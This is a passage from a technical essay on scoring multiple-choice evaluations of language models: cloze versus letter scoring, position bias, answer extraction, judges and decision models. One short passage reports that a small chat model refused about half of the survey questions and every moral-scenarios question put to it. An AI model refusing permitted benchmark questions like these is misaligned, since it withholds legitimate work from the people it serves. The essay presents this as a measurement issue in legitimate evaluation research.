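ParaEval, the remedy Janeiro and colleagues propose, returns to the idea of scoring several wordings per answer. Another language model writes up to five paraphrases of every option, and each option gets the log-likelihood of its best wording. This brought the gaps between matched models below one point. Paraphrasing only the gold answer raised accuracy by 8 to 14 points, which Janeiro and colleagues take as a sign that many errors come from wording. But part of that rise is automatic, because the best wording can never score below the original. Paraphrasing the distractors as well makes the comparison fairer. Short paraphrases still have an advantage because ParaEval uses the raw sum of token log-probabilities. It also needs several times as many model runs.

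Most evaluators still use the simpler rules, and the choice of rule can change a large share of the answers. In *Consistency Without Alignment* (2026), the raw sum, the per-token average and PMI chose the same option only about 60% of the time. The researchers rejected the per-token average because it replaces a bias toward short options with one toward predictable options. They chose PMI as their main score before seeing any results, and also computed the other two. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) also rescored its cloze results under all three rules. Choosing the main rule in advance and computing the others are good habits, because an evaluator who picks the rule after seeing the scores can easily end up with the one that gives a favored model the best result.

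## Showing the options and reading the letter

Letter scoring makes corrections for length and wording unnecessary, because the model only has to choose a letter. For the plates question, the prompt contains the question, then five lines from "A. dishwasher" and "B. kitchen cupboard" to "E. oven", then the word "Answer:". The evaluator runs the model once on this prompt and compares the probabilities of the five letters as the next token.

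Most tokenizers have two tokens for a letter, "A" and " A" with a space in front, and a model may divide its probability between them. The evaluator can pool such variants by adding their probabilities. If $S_k$ is the set of tokens that stand for letter $k$, the pooled log-probability is

$$L_k = \log \sum_{s \in S_k} P(s \mid x)$$

Pasa, Najjar and colleagues (2026), in *alkhder at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks*, use this formula in a system that picks the one true statement about an image out of three. In the plates question, with invented numbers, pooling changes the answer:

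| Option | With space | Without space | Pooled | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. dishwasher | **0.30** | 0.02 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| B. kitchen cupboard (gold) | 0.26 | 0.10 | **0.36** | **0.45** |
| C. table | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| D. sink | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| E. oven | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The model is wrong if the evaluator reads only the tokens with a space, but right if the evaluator pools the probabilities of the tokens for each letter. The pooled probabilities sum to 0.80, and dividing each by 0.80 gives the rescaled column, which sums to one. Rescaling never changes the order of the options.

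Gu and colleagues avoid the split differently. They put a space before each letter in the list of options, so the letter in the list and the letter after "Answer:" are the same token, and they score only that token.

"Kitchen cupboard" and "oven" are now each represented by a one-token letter, so the evaluator doesn't need to correct for length. "Kitchen cupboard" also no longer loses probability to "cupboard" or "cabinet", because the list of letters leads the model to answer with a letter instead of either word. Letter scoring can also handle questions that make no sense without their options, such as those that begin "Which of the following" or offer "None of the above".

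### Tying the letter to its option

But letter scoring requires the model to connect the letter B with the words "kitchen cupboard" earlier in the prompt, an ability often called symbol binding. Robinson and Wingate, in a 2023 paper that Lee and colleagues discuss, attribute the success of letter scoring to how well a model makes this connection. A model that has learned where plates go can still fail to match that answer to its letter.

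Gu and colleagues ran letter scoring as well as cloze scoring on their 15 base models, again with five worked examples. These are some of the CommonsenseQA accuracies, in percent:

| Model | Letters | Cloze |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 6.7B | 20.5 | 62.1 |
| Falcon 7B | 20.2 | 73.4 |
| OLMo 7B | 20.8 | 70.8 |
| OLMo 7B, later version | 85.8 | 70.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 73.9 | 69.9 |
| Llama 3 70B | 83.2 | 75.8 |

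Eight of the 15 models scored between 18% and 21% with letters, which is what guessing gives, although their cloze scores ran from 51% to 73%. The clearest example is the two OLMo models, which have the same size and nearly the same cloze score. With letters, the earlier version scores at chance and the later one scores 65 points above chance. A difference in everyday knowledge can't easily explain that gap. With letters, the later version also beats Llama 3 70B, a model ten times its size, which it does on no other benchmark in the comparison. My guess is that its training text may have contained questions very like these, but that would be hard to check.

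Models learn to answer with letters during training. Gu and colleagues followed the later OLMo model on MMLU, the exam-style benchmark. Its letter score stayed at chance until it had seen about 400 billion tokens, while its cloze score was already well above chance. The letter score then climbed past the cloze score, which levelled off. A developer who watched only the letter score would have seen no progress early in training.

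### Favorite letters

A model can also give a higher probability to a letter or a place in the list, regardless of which option is there. Suppose the model's logit for letter $k$ is $v_i + b_k$, where $v_i$ is a value for the option $i$ at that letter and $b_k$ is a bonus for the letter itself. Let the values be 1.0 for "cupboard" and 0.6 for "dishwasher", and the bonuses 0.7 for A and 0 for B. If "dishwasher" is option A, it wins by 1.3 to 1.0, but if "cupboard" is option A, it wins by 1.7 to 0.6, so the model's answer depends on the order of the list.

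The usual remedy is to ask the question several times with the options in different places and average each option's score. With $K$ options, $K$ rotations of the list are enough to put every option in every place once:

$$\text{score}_i = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{r=1}^{K} L_{k(i,r)}$$

Here $k(i,r)$ is the letter that option $i$ has in rotation $r$. Every option gets each bonus exactly once, so the bonuses add the same amount to all the scores and cancel when the options are compared. In the example, "cupboard" averages 1.35 and "dishwasher" 0.95, and the gap of 0.4 is the true difference in value. Converting logits to log-probabilities subtracts the same constant from every letter in a run, so the bonuses also cancel for log-probabilities.

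Pasa and colleagues use this formula with three rotations. The formula removes only a fixed preference for a letter or position. Rotating a list keeps most neighbors together, so if an option benefits from coming right after an absurd one, it largely keeps that advantage. Averaging over every order would remove this advantage too, but five options have 120 orders.

Even the five rotations of a CommonsenseQA question require five times as much computation, and Gu and colleagues decided against them. They argue that the gold answers in their benchmarks fall about equally often on each letter, so a model that always picks B scores near chance. That protects against inflated scores, but a milder preference can still make a model miss questions it would otherwise get right. Gu and colleagues do balance the letters in their five worked examples, only one of which has the answer A.

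### Twenty-two models, two formats

Lee and colleagues compared the two procedures on 22 models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, with between 0.6 and 24 billion parameters. Half were base models and half were instruction-tuned. The prompts contained no worked examples, and the cloze scores are averages per token. These are the mean accuracies, in percent:

| Benchmark | Letters | Cloze |
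|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 89.1 | 62.6 |
| ARC-Challenge | 77.8 | 41.5 |
| MMLU | 63.6 | 40.1 |
| OpenBookQA | 73.5 | 43.9 |
| CommonsenseQA | 69.4 | 39.7 |
| HellaSwag | 34.4 | 70.8 |
| PIQA | 60.3 | 78.0 |
| WinoGrande | 58.1 | 65.6 |

Showing the options and reading the letter scores 30 points higher on CommonsenseQA and 36 points lower on HellaSwag. Lee and colleagues attribute the difference to the kind of task. Continuing a passage, as in HellaSwag, is what a language model learns to do. CommonsenseQA questions often have no obvious answer until the options narrow it down. "Unlike young people, older people can do what?" has many sensible answers, and a model that has not seen the options is unlikely to put much probability on "grow shorter".

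That account is plausible, but the size of the gaps owes a lot to the missing worked examples, which raise cloze scores on CommonsenseQA so much. This is how ten examples change both scores for three base models:

| Benchmark and model | Letters, none | Cloze, none | Letters, ten | Cloze, ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA, Llama 3.2 1B | 51.7 | 39.2 | 28.7 | 61.4 |
| CommonsenseQA, Llama 3.1 8B | 70.8 | 45.9 | 75.5 | 72.3 |
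| CommonsenseQA, Qwen3 8B | 85.9 | 31.1 | 85.6 | 73.8 |
| HellaSwag, Llama 3.2 1B | 25.1 | 62.7 | 25.7 | 63.4 |
| HellaSwag, Llama 3.1 8B | 25.2 | 78.5 | 53.8 | 78.8 |
| HellaSwag, Qwen3 8B | 29.2 | 75.8 | 85.5 | 76.7 |

On CommonsenseQA, ten examples cut the 8-billion-parameter Llama model's gap from 25 points to 3. Examples reverse the result for the smallest model, lowering its letter score by 23 points and raising its cloze score by 22. Perhaps a model this small copies letters from the examples instead of using the options.

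The low HellaSwag letter scores without examples seem to reflect the models' failure to choose among the options more than a weak grasp of the passages. All six Llama and Mistral base models, from 1 to 24 billion parameters, scored between 25.1% and 25.3% with letters. If six models guessed independently on 10,042 questions, their scores would differ by about a point, so these models probably gave the same letter nearly every time. One worked example raised the largest model's score from 25% to 75%, and ten raised it to 82%, about the same as its cloze score. Qwen3 8B ends up scoring nine points higher with letters than with cloze scoring, even though HellaSwag is supposed to suit cloze scoring.

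The choice of models matters as much as the choice of examples. Gu and colleagues tested 15 base models, many of them older and weaker. On CommonsenseQA, these models averaged about 45% with letters and 68% with cloze scoring, the opposite order from the 22-model comparison. An average over models is weak evidence about which format suits a benchmark unless it comes with a list of the models and the number of examples.

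### Recall and recognition

Even with strong models and good prompts, the two procedures measure different things, because the distractors are part of the question only in letter scoring. They can help the model, which can rule out the absurd ones and infer from the list what kind of answer is expected, but they can also mislead it.

Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, measured how often showing a model answer options makes it miss a question it had answered correctly. They asked five models 874 questions without options, and the models wrote a correct answer 35% of the time. For the questions each model had answered correctly, they then added three distractors and compared the probabilities of the option letters. The models picked the correct answer only 52% of the time, while random guessing would give 25%.

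The distractors were all chosen to be better known than the gold answer, judged by Wikipedia page views, and Abdallah and colleagues attribute the loss in accuracy to the distractors' fame. They report that 99.8% of the errors went to an option more popular than the gold answer, but with these distractors almost any error would. Across all 874 questions, Llama 3 8B was no less accurate with famous distractors (45.5%) than with randomly chosen ones (44.9%). The loss may come mostly from offering plausible alternatives at all, or from weak symbol binding.

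The same figures also show that the list helped. Llama 3 8B wrote a correct answer to 336 of the questions and chose the correct option for 61% of those once it saw the list. Its overall accuracy was 45.5%, so it must have picked the gold answer on about 36% of the questions it had missed, compared with 25% from guessing. A letter score therefore counts some answers that the model could recognize or work out but would not have written, and misses some that it would have written.

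### Keeping the better of two scores

OLMES, the standard that Gu and colleagues propose, runs both formats on every benchmark and reports the higher score. For small base models, this means reporting the cloze score. Pythia 1B's letter scores are mostly indistinguishable from guessing. They average 34% over ten benchmarks, compared with 49% for cloze scoring, so OLMES reports 49%.

Strong models need the letter run because cloze scores alone would hide most of the progress from one strong model to the next. On ARC-Challenge, a set of harder science questions, Llama 3 70B scores 69.0% with cloze scoring and 93.7% with letters. Cloze scores flatten out as models improve, partly because some of the questions can't be answered properly without the options.

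Taking the higher of two scores favors the model, partly through luck. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 70% under both formats. With the 1,221 questions of CommonsenseQA's validation set, each measured score has a standard error of about 1.3 points, and the higher of two independent scores is on average 0.56 standard errors, or 0.7 points, above the true accuracy. The real gain is smaller because both runs use the same questions, so their errors partly coincide. This gain hardly matters next to gaps of 20 or 50 points between the formats, but it could decide a close ranking.

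The rule also favors some models over others, and this objection is harder to dismiss. Falcon 7B and the later OLMo 7B average 66.9% and 68.0% with cloze scoring over the ten benchmarks. Falcon can't use letters, so OLMES reports its cloze average. The OLMo model does better with letters on six benchmarks and with cloze scoring on four, and choosing the better format each time gives it 75.5%, higher than its average in either format. This widens its lead over Falcon from about one point to nearly nine. Some of the increase comes from knowledge that cloze scoring missed and some from skill at multiple choice, but the reported score doesn't separate the two. Gu and colleagues also publish both scores, and comparing them is more informative than reading only the higher one.

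Lee and colleagues extended the idea by training a small classifier to choose a format for each question. Accuracy fell on nearly every benchmark when they trained it on people's judgments of which format fits a question. When they instead trained it on which format had worked for the model, accuracy was higher than with the better single format, by an average of 7.4 points on PIQA and 5.7 on HellaSwag.

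These gains are suspect because the classifier's input includes the index of the correct answer. Llama 3.2 1B scores 49.1% on PIQA with letters, about what it would get by always choosing the same one of the two options. A classifier that knows the correct answer could send the questions that letter scoring gets right to letter scoring and the rest to cloze scoring, where the model scores 76.7%. That would yield 49.1% plus 76.7% of the remaining 50.9%, or 88.1%, and the reported score is 88.4%. The same calculation for HellaSwag gives 72.1%, and the reported score is 71.8%. Most of this model's improvement probably comes from the answer leaking into the choice of format.

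### Decision models

In autumn 2026, several companies began selling models that only choose among options. *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (Munot, 2026) tested three of them: Jev from TypeSafe AI, d1 from Liquid AI, and GPT-6 Luna Decisions from OpenAI. The user sends context, an instruction and a list of options, and the model returns a probability for each option. The probabilities sum to one, and the model writes no text.

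Jev accepts up to 255 options. It can also place a text on a scale of two to ten levels, or give the probability that the answer to a yes-or-no question is yes. Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev*, ran it on 37 datasets without worked examples. Jev scored 88.2% on CommonsenseQA and 95.5% on HellaSwag, and the 346,009 requests cost less than ten dollars in total. TypeSafe has not published Jev's training data, so Deußer and colleagues can't rule out that the model saw some of the questions in training.

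TypeSafe credits Jev's abilities to a special architecture and training method, but letter scoring on an ordinary model comes close. Geuter, Cheng and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Releasing the Inner Jev*, gave instruction-tuned models a prompt with lettered options, told them to answer with one letter, and took the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ of the letters at the end of the prompt. They applied softmax to these logits alone:

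$$p_k = \frac{\exp(z_k)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} \exp(z_j)}$$

This is the rescaled probability from the plates example, without pooling variants. Rescaling could hide that a model gives the letters very little probability, but Deußer and colleagues found that two open models put a median of at least 0.997 of their raw probability on the valid answer codes.

Geuter and colleagues then adjusted the temperature so that the probabilities better matched how often the answers were right, which leaves the chosen option unchanged. On their own set of 2,352 questions, scored for both accuracy and the quality of the probabilities, Google's Gemma 4 31B got 79.6 points without further training, and Jev got 80.1. Gemma reached 89.0 after training on 261,561 decisions, but that score is less impressive than it looks because the program that wrote about a quarter of the test questions also wrote some of the training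 questions. Deußer and colleagues found a slightly larger advantage for Jev. It beat Qwen3.8-27B, scored by the same kind of readout, on 27 of the 37 datasets, though the difference exceeded the margin of error on only 11.

A model that answers in a single step can't reason in writing first. Duan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *General Decision Models*, measured how much this hurts performance on 10,938 questions from a range of fields. The calibration error in the last column is the average gap, in points, between a model's confidence and the share of its answers that were right.

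| Model | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 78.4 | 5.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, direct answer | 73.8 | 17.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, with reasoning | 79.5 | 10.1 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash, with reasoning | 80.4 | 7.8 |
| GPT-6 Luna, direct answer | 80.9 | 11.6 |
| SII-Decision-27B | 79.2 | 1.5 |

Jev comes within about two points of the models that reason, and its probabilities are more reliable. It falls behind in medicine, finance and law, where answers depend on specialist knowledge not given in the question. The researchers built their own model, SII-Decision-27B, from Qwen3.8-27B. They let Qwen reason, recorded the probabilities it then gave the options, and trained SII-Decision-27B to give those probabilities immediately. The new model is nearly as accurate as Qwen with reasoning and takes about a tenth of a second per question.

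All these results concern questions with one correct option. Munot tested questions with several correct options and found that the models put most of the probability on one of them. One question asks which of two tennis players, Maria Sharapova or Chanda Rubin, is older, and offers ten passages to choose from. Answering it requires both the passage with Rubin's date of birth and the one with Sharapova's. All three decision models gave Rubin's passage more than 0.90 and Sharapova's less than 0.10.

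Rubin's passage might be more useful, so Munot also built lists of five identical copies of a correct option, each of which should get a probability of 0.20. Munot put each list in all five rotations and measured the average gap between the copies with the highest and lowest probabilities. The gap was 17 to 26 points for Jev, depending on the dataset, 37 to 77 for d1, and 51 to 79 for GPT-6 Luna Decisions. d1 and GPT-6 Luna Decisions chose the first copy in 76% to 98% of cases. Yet when a list had only one correct option, moving it from first to tenth place changed the accuracy of Jev and d1 by at most four points. A preference for a position can therefore decide the outcome when the options are equally good, even if it has little effect on ordinary accuracy tests.

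This makes it risky to follow the companies' suggestion of using a probability threshold to pick out correct options. Even the best threshold for each dataset selected exactly the correct options in only 34% to 64% of cases. For lists of ten options, the best threshold was between 0.02 and 0.08. Asking a separate yes-or-no question about each option did worse in eight of nine comparisons. When no option was correct, Jev and d1 still chose one, with an average top probability between 0.49 and 0.87.

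Rescaled letter probabilities must also sum to one over the listed options. Some HellaSwag questions have more than one correct option, and on these a model may give the gold answer 0.05 because it gave an equally good option 0.90. An evaluator would be wrong to conclude from the 0.05 that the model doesn't know the answer.

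## Judging the text a model writes

Generated-answer scoring grades the text a model writes. A poor prompt or poor decoding settings can lead a model to answer wrongly when it could have answered correctly, and a poor extraction rule or grader can mark a correct answer wrong.

### From prompt to grade

The prompt for the plates question might list the lettered options and end with an instruction on how to format the reply. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues, 2026) compared three versions of this instruction. The strict version requires the model to reply only with "Final answer: X", where X is a letter. The soft version allows the model to reason first, as long as it ends with those words. The free version sets no format.

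The position of the task instruction also affects accuracy. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) moved the instruction away from the text it applied to. This lowered the accuracy of five small models by 6 to 47 points when the task was to sort news items by topic or to label a sentence positive or negative. On two sets of exam-style questions, it changed accuracy by at most 6 points.

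The evaluator chooses between greedy decoding and sampling, and sets a maximum output length. A model that is still reasoning when it reaches that length is cut off before it gives an answer.

Next, a program has to find the answer in the response. Many evaluators use a search pattern, such as "take whatever follows the words 'Final answer:'", and then check whether the result is identical to the gold letter. Here are three invented responses to the plates question, all of which choose the gold answer, B:

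| Response | First character | Text after "Final answer:" |
|---|---|---|
| B | B | nothing |
| Sure! Plates go in the cupboard, so B. | S | nothing |
| A cupboard is the usual place. Final answer: B) kitchen cupboard | A | B) kitchen cupboard |

A rule that reads the first character scores only the first response correctly, and it counts the third as choosing the dishwasher. The search pattern finds an answer only in the third response, and an exact match still marks that answer wrong because "B) kitchen cupboard" is not identical to "B".

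Mistakes like these can reorder a ranking. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues ran 36 instruction-tuned models on 15 tasks and graded the responses with both a search pattern and another language model, Nemotron. On multiple-choice tasks, Qwen-3 32B's accuracy was 23.8 points lower when graded by the pattern than by Nemotron, and the model ranked about 18 places lower. The pattern found an answer in nearly all responses, but the extracted text often did not match the gold letter, probably for the same reason as in the third row above. These mismatches caused nearly all the loss. Gemma-3 4B lost no accuracy and rose six places.

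A grading model, usually called a judge, reads the whole response. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues used Nemotron as the judge, giving it the question, the gold answer and the response, and asking whether the final answer was equivalent to the gold one. They also had 11 people label 3,212 responses, and these labels agreed with Nemotron's 97.5% of the time. A third of the disagreements concerned answers that were open to interpretation, and 22% concerned long responses containing several possible answers. People had misread the response in 19% of the disagreements, and Nemotron had in 17%.

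Running a large judge is expensive, so the researchers trained a small classifier on about a million of its verdicts. On MMLU, the classifier agreed with Nemotron on 98.5% of responses, compared with 88.1% for the search pattern. But Nemotron is only a stand-in for human judgment. If $A_S$ is a grader's agreement with the judge, $\rho$ is the judge's agreement with people, and the two kinds of error are independent, the grader's agreement with people is

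$$A_H = (2\rho - 1)\,A_S + 1 - \rho$$

On MMLU, $\rho$ was 96.4%, which implies that the classifier agreed with people about 95% of the time. That is still far better than the search pattern, but the classifier's errors could easily cause a one-point difference between two models.

### Do written answers match the probabilities?

In 2024, several groups scored the same questions both ways. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, tested six instruction-tuned models from the Llama 2 and Mistral families on MMLU and on 414 survey questions about public issues. They recorded which option letter had the highest probability as the first token of the response, then had the model write its response with greedy decoding and checked whether it chose the same option.

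Finding the choice in the text was hard. Simple string matching classified only 55% of the survey responses correctly. A Mistral model given four examples classified 72% correctly, and the same model trained on 1,000 labeled responses reached 99%.

On the survey questions, the letter with the highest first-token probability didn't match the generated text 66.2% of the time for the smallest Llama 2 model and 13.3% for the largest. Some responses opened with a phrase such as "Sure", and others were refusals. The smallest model refused about half of the survey questions and every MMLU question in the subject of moral scenarios. A model that refuses still gets credit under first-token scoring if the correct letter has the highest probability, but it gets none when the generated answer is scored.

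A follow-up, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Look at the Text*, added Google's Gemma 7B. These are the MMLU results, in percent:

| Model | First-token accuracy | Written-answer accuracy | Questions with different choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 30.2 | 50.8 | 56.8 |
| Llama 2 7B | 34.9 | 43.1 | 51.4 |
| Llama 2 13B | 40.2 | 47.6 | 35.3 |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 53.2 | 53.6 | 10.2 |

Gemma usually began by repeating the word "Answer:", so the evaluator compared the probabilities of letters at a point where the model was not about to write one. Mistral followed the instruction to reply with a single letter, and its two scores are nearly the same. For Llama 2 7B, the two methods chose different options on half of the questions, but accuracy differed by only eight points, so many of the disagreements must have been between two wrong options or have cancelled out. The earlier paper reported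 the same 34.9% for this model's first tokens but 41.0% for its written answers, so scores for written answers can differ by two points between papers that use much the same method.

Written answers were also steadier for Gemma, though not for Mistral. Wang and colleagues shuffled the options repeatedly and measured the entropy of each model's choices, which is zero if the model always picks the same option and grows as its choices spread out. Gemma's entropy was 0.87 for first tokens and 0.56 for written answers, while Mistral's was 0.52 for both.

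These results count against reading the first token of a chatbot's reply, but they are weaker evidence against letter scoring in general. Lyu, Wu and Aji (2024), in *Beyond Probabilities*, ended the prompt with "The correct answer is" before comparing the letters. Both groups tested the Llama 2 chat models on MMLU, so their accuracies can be put side by side:

| Model | Wang: first token | Wang: written | Lyu: letter after the phrase | Lyu: written |
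|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 34.9 | 41.0 | 41.3 | 40.0 |
| Llama 2 13B | 40.2 | 47.6 | 48.5 | 47.0 |
| Llama 2 70B | 53.9 | 55.6 | 56.6 | 55.5 |

The written scores are nearly the same in both studies. The letter scores are three to eight points higher in the second study, which puts them slightly above the written ones. The two studies differed in other ways too, but the most likely explanation is that the phrase led the models to give a letter next. An evaluator can add up the raw probabilities of the letters, and a small total means the model was about to write something else. The totals were large for the two open models that Deußer and colleagues checked.

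Two scoring methods can reach similar accuracy while choosing different answers. Lyu and colleagues tested ten models on three benchmarks. On MMLU, the base version of Llama 2 7B scored 31.8% by the probabilities of the option letters and 32.6% by its written answers, but the two methods chose different options on 31% of the questions. Agreement was generally higher for the instruction-tuned models, reaching 84.5% for the largest. They also scored the models by the probability of each option's full text, with all the options in the prompt. This gave a higher MMLU score than the written answers for nine of the ten models, by up to 11.6 points.

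*Predictions from language models for multiple-choice tasks are not robust* (Tsvilodub, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared five methods on questions about irony, humor, metaphor and other nonliteral language. The methods were grading free text by hand, scoring each option's text, scoring its label, averaging the model's ratings of each option on a five-point scale, and comparing numerical representations of the prompt and the options. Label scoring did best for three of the four models, while free text did slightly better for GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct. The choice of method seemed to matter more for weaker models. The finer rankings of methods are uncertain because there were only 20 to 40 questions for each kind of language. But the study supports its main warning that researchers who can choose a method after seeing the results can report very different scores for the same model.

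### Answers lost in extraction

Newer models follow instructions better, but some still lose most of their score to the format. Alikhani, Bagherifard and colleagues (2025), in *PERCOR*, built a Persian commonsense benchmark in which the model picks the right ending for a passage from four candidates. They told 32 models to return only the number of their choice. Strict grading accepted only a response identical to the correct number. They then graded the same responses again after a simple program had extracted the last digit from 1 to 4. Five models gained a lot from this, and these are their accuracies in percent:

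| Model | Strict | After extraction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 78.3 | 86.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 51.2 | 82.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 11.2 | 79.6 |
| Aya Expanse 32B | 5.9 | 63.3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.8 | 24.1 |

The other 27 models changed by less than 0.05 points. Llama 3.3 70B scores below chance under strict grading, but after extraction it beats Gemma 3 27B, at 76.3%. The smallest Llama model also gains 23 points, which only brings it up to chance (25%). The rule could still misread a response that ends by explaining why option 3 is wrong, so even the scores in the second column may be too low for models that add long explanations.

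Reasoning makes the answer harder to extract because it moves to the end of the text. Karmakar and Chatterjee describe a case in which their own software marked a response right if the response, or its last non-empty line, began with the gold letter. Five small models scored between 70.5% and 89.7% on ARC-Challenge with ordinary prompts. When the prompt asked for reasoning, accuracy fell to between 9.8% and 19.8%, since a last line such as "The answer is B" doesn't begin with the gold letter. Changing only the grader recovered most of the lost accuracy. A fall below the 25% expected from guessing is a good reason to read some of the responses before drawing conclusions about the model.

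Some evidence suggests that likelihood scores are steadier. In *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias*, Sorokovikova, Eremenko and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3.1 8B 1,800 MMLU questions under prompts that assigned it different identities, such as "You are a female". Its scores varied less across subjects and identities when the researchers compared the log-likelihoods of the four answer letters (an average standard deviation of 1.3 points) than when the model wrote its answer (2.0 points). For the written answers, they told the model to write only a letter and sampled at a low temperature, which adds a little randomness. Wang and colleagues found the opposite, so neither method is steadier in every set-up.

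### Grading a free answer against a reference

Most of these studies showed the model the options before it wrote its answer. The options can reveal the answer, as they do in HellaSwag. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small model to pick the right ending without seeing the passage. It scored 87% on HellaSwag and 93% on GoldenSwag, a subset that Chizhov and colleagues had selected to reduce such faults.

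Chandak and colleagues propose that the model answer the question in its own words, without seeing the answer options. A second model then decides whether that answer matches the gold answer. The second model does not have to solve the question, so its task is easier than that of a judge with no gold answer.

To test the idea, they used the hardest problems in MATH, a set of competition problems. A rule-based program can check these answers, so it served as the ground truth for what Qwen2.5 7B wrote. They compared each grading method with the program, question by question, using Scott's $\pi$:

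$$\pi = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}, \qquad p_e = q^2 + (1-q)^2$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of questions on which the two graders agree, $q$ is the average share they mark correct, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

| Method | Scott's $\pi$ |
|---|---|
| Cloze scoring | 0.07 |
| Multiple choice with the options shown | 0.26 |
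| Model accepts or rejects each option separately | 0.43 |
| DeepSeek-V3 as judge, no reference answer | 0.72 |
| Qwen3 1.7B matching against the reference | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-V3 matching against the reference | 0.98 |

Accepting or rejecting each option separately gave an accuracy of about 50%, close to the 52% from answer matching. At that accuracy, a $\pi$ of 0.43 means the method agreed with the program on only about 71% of the questions. Its overall score was still nearly right because it marked wrong answers correct about as often as it marked correct answers wrong.

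The value of 0.07 for cloze scoring was measured against whether the model's own written solution was right, so cloze scores give almost no information about which competition problems this model can solve in writing. They may still be useful for questions that need no working, such as where clean plates go.

For subjects without an automatic checker, people graded 800 responses to questions from MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Even small models matched answers to the reference nearly as consistently as two people did. Frontier models judging without a reference did worse, and in more than 80% of their errors they accepted a wrong answer. When models answered GPQA-Diamond without seeing the options, accuracy fell by more than 20 points, and the best model scored 60%. The ranking of the 17 models also changed, with several small chat models moving up.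 Matching was no more expensive than multiple choice, because models wrote longer responses when they saw options, often solving the problem first and then going through the options one by one.

The method works only if the question has one correct answer. Chandak and colleagues dropped more than half of the questions, which were too vague without their options or had several good answers, and mostly science and mathematics questions remained. CommonsenseQA would probably lose even more. For the question about what older people can do, a matcher should reject nearly every sensible answer, because the gold answer is "grow shorter". Chandak and colleagues did not test whether a model could get credit from the matcher by giving a vague answer or listing several.

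### Reasoning before the answer

A likelihood score uses the probability of the answer immediately after the question, $P(a \mid x)$. A model that reasons first writes some text $r$, and its answer then depends on that text as well. The probability that it ends with the answer $a$ is a sum over all the reasoning it might write:

$$P_{\text{reason}}(a \mid x) = \sum_r P(r \mid x)\, P(a \mid x, r)$$

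A model asked for 17 × 24 may give "408" a probability of only 0.10 if it answers immediately, but 0.99 after writing out that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68. If it writes correct working nine times out of ten and never reaches 408 otherwise, its total probability of answering 408 is about 0.89. Correcting the 0.10 for length or wording can't recover this total, because the scored text leaves out the steps that make the answer probable. An evaluator can't add up the probabilities of every possible line of reasoning that ends in 408, but can estimate the total from the share of sampled responses that do.

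The gain from reasoning depends on the task. These are average accuracies for the 36 models in the study by Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues, in percent:

| Benchmark | Likelihood | Answer only | Reasoning allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 65.0 | 84.6 | 84.9 |
| MMLU | 39.9 | 59.4 | 62.0 |
| MMLU-Pro | 21.1 | 38.0 | 44.3 |
| GPQA | 25.9 | 32.3 | 31.8 |
| GSM8K (math word problems) | – | 43.1 | 73.6 |

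The researchers conclude that likelihood scoring severely understates what models can do. It does here, but the main reason isn't that it gives the models no chance to reason, since the "answer only" responses contain no reasoning either and account for nearly all of the gain on MMLU. The likelihood column resembles the cloze scores in the 22-model comparison by Lee and colleagues, where letter scoring did more than 20 points better on MMLU, so much of the gap is probably due to the format. Reasoning adds 30 points on math word problems but almost nothing on grade-school science, and commonsense questions are more like the science ones.

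On reasoning tasks, a likelihood score can still replace judging written answers and use less compute, if the scored text includes the reasoning steps. Hangya and colleagues compared likelihood scores with the accuracy of written answers throughout the training of base models. On GSM8K, the log-likelihood of the full worked solution had an average correlation of 0.81 with written accuracy, compared with 0.13 for the final number alone.

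Scoring distractors along with the correct answer worked on all four kinds of task the researchers tried, with average correlations between 0.71 and 0.87. A simple regression on the three previous checkpoints predicted the next checkpoint's score on generated answers with an error of at most 5.4 points. That is accurate enough to follow a model during training, but the researchers still advise generating answers from time to time. They tested only base models with up to about seven billion parameters, so the result may not apply to large models trained to reason at length.

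The difference between scoring text and writing it is especially clear in diffusion language models, which start from masked text and fill it in over several steps. *Speculative Refinement* (2026) points out that the number of steps affects the quality of what such a model writes but not its likelihood score.

### Tables that mix the two methods

Many companies withhold their models' probabilities, so outsiders have to grade what those models write. Researchers can use either method on open models, and likelihood usually takes less compute. Many therefore score open models by likelihood and closed models by their written answers, and print the results in one table.

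Raimondi and colleagues judged closed models by their generated text and open models by the probability of each answer option, using the same mathematics questions. Only the closed models could therefore lose points for a badly formatted reply, and only the open ones could lose points because an option was unusually worded. The researchers also looked for faulty questions by computing the share of eight models, from both groups, that got each one wrong. Mixing methods does less harm for this purpose, because people reviewed the flagged questions by hand.

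The MMLU results in *Look at the Text* illustrate how much a table that mixes the two methods can mislead. If Llama 2 13B were a closed model and Gemma 7B an open one, the table would show Llama's written score, 47.6%, beside Gemma's first-token score, 30.2%, and Llama would lead by 17 points. When both write their answers, Gemma leads by three. Subtracting a fixed amount from the written scores would not help, because the gap between the two methods ranged from 0.4 to 20.6 points across four models. In the study by Lyu and colleagues, the first-token score was often the higher of the two.

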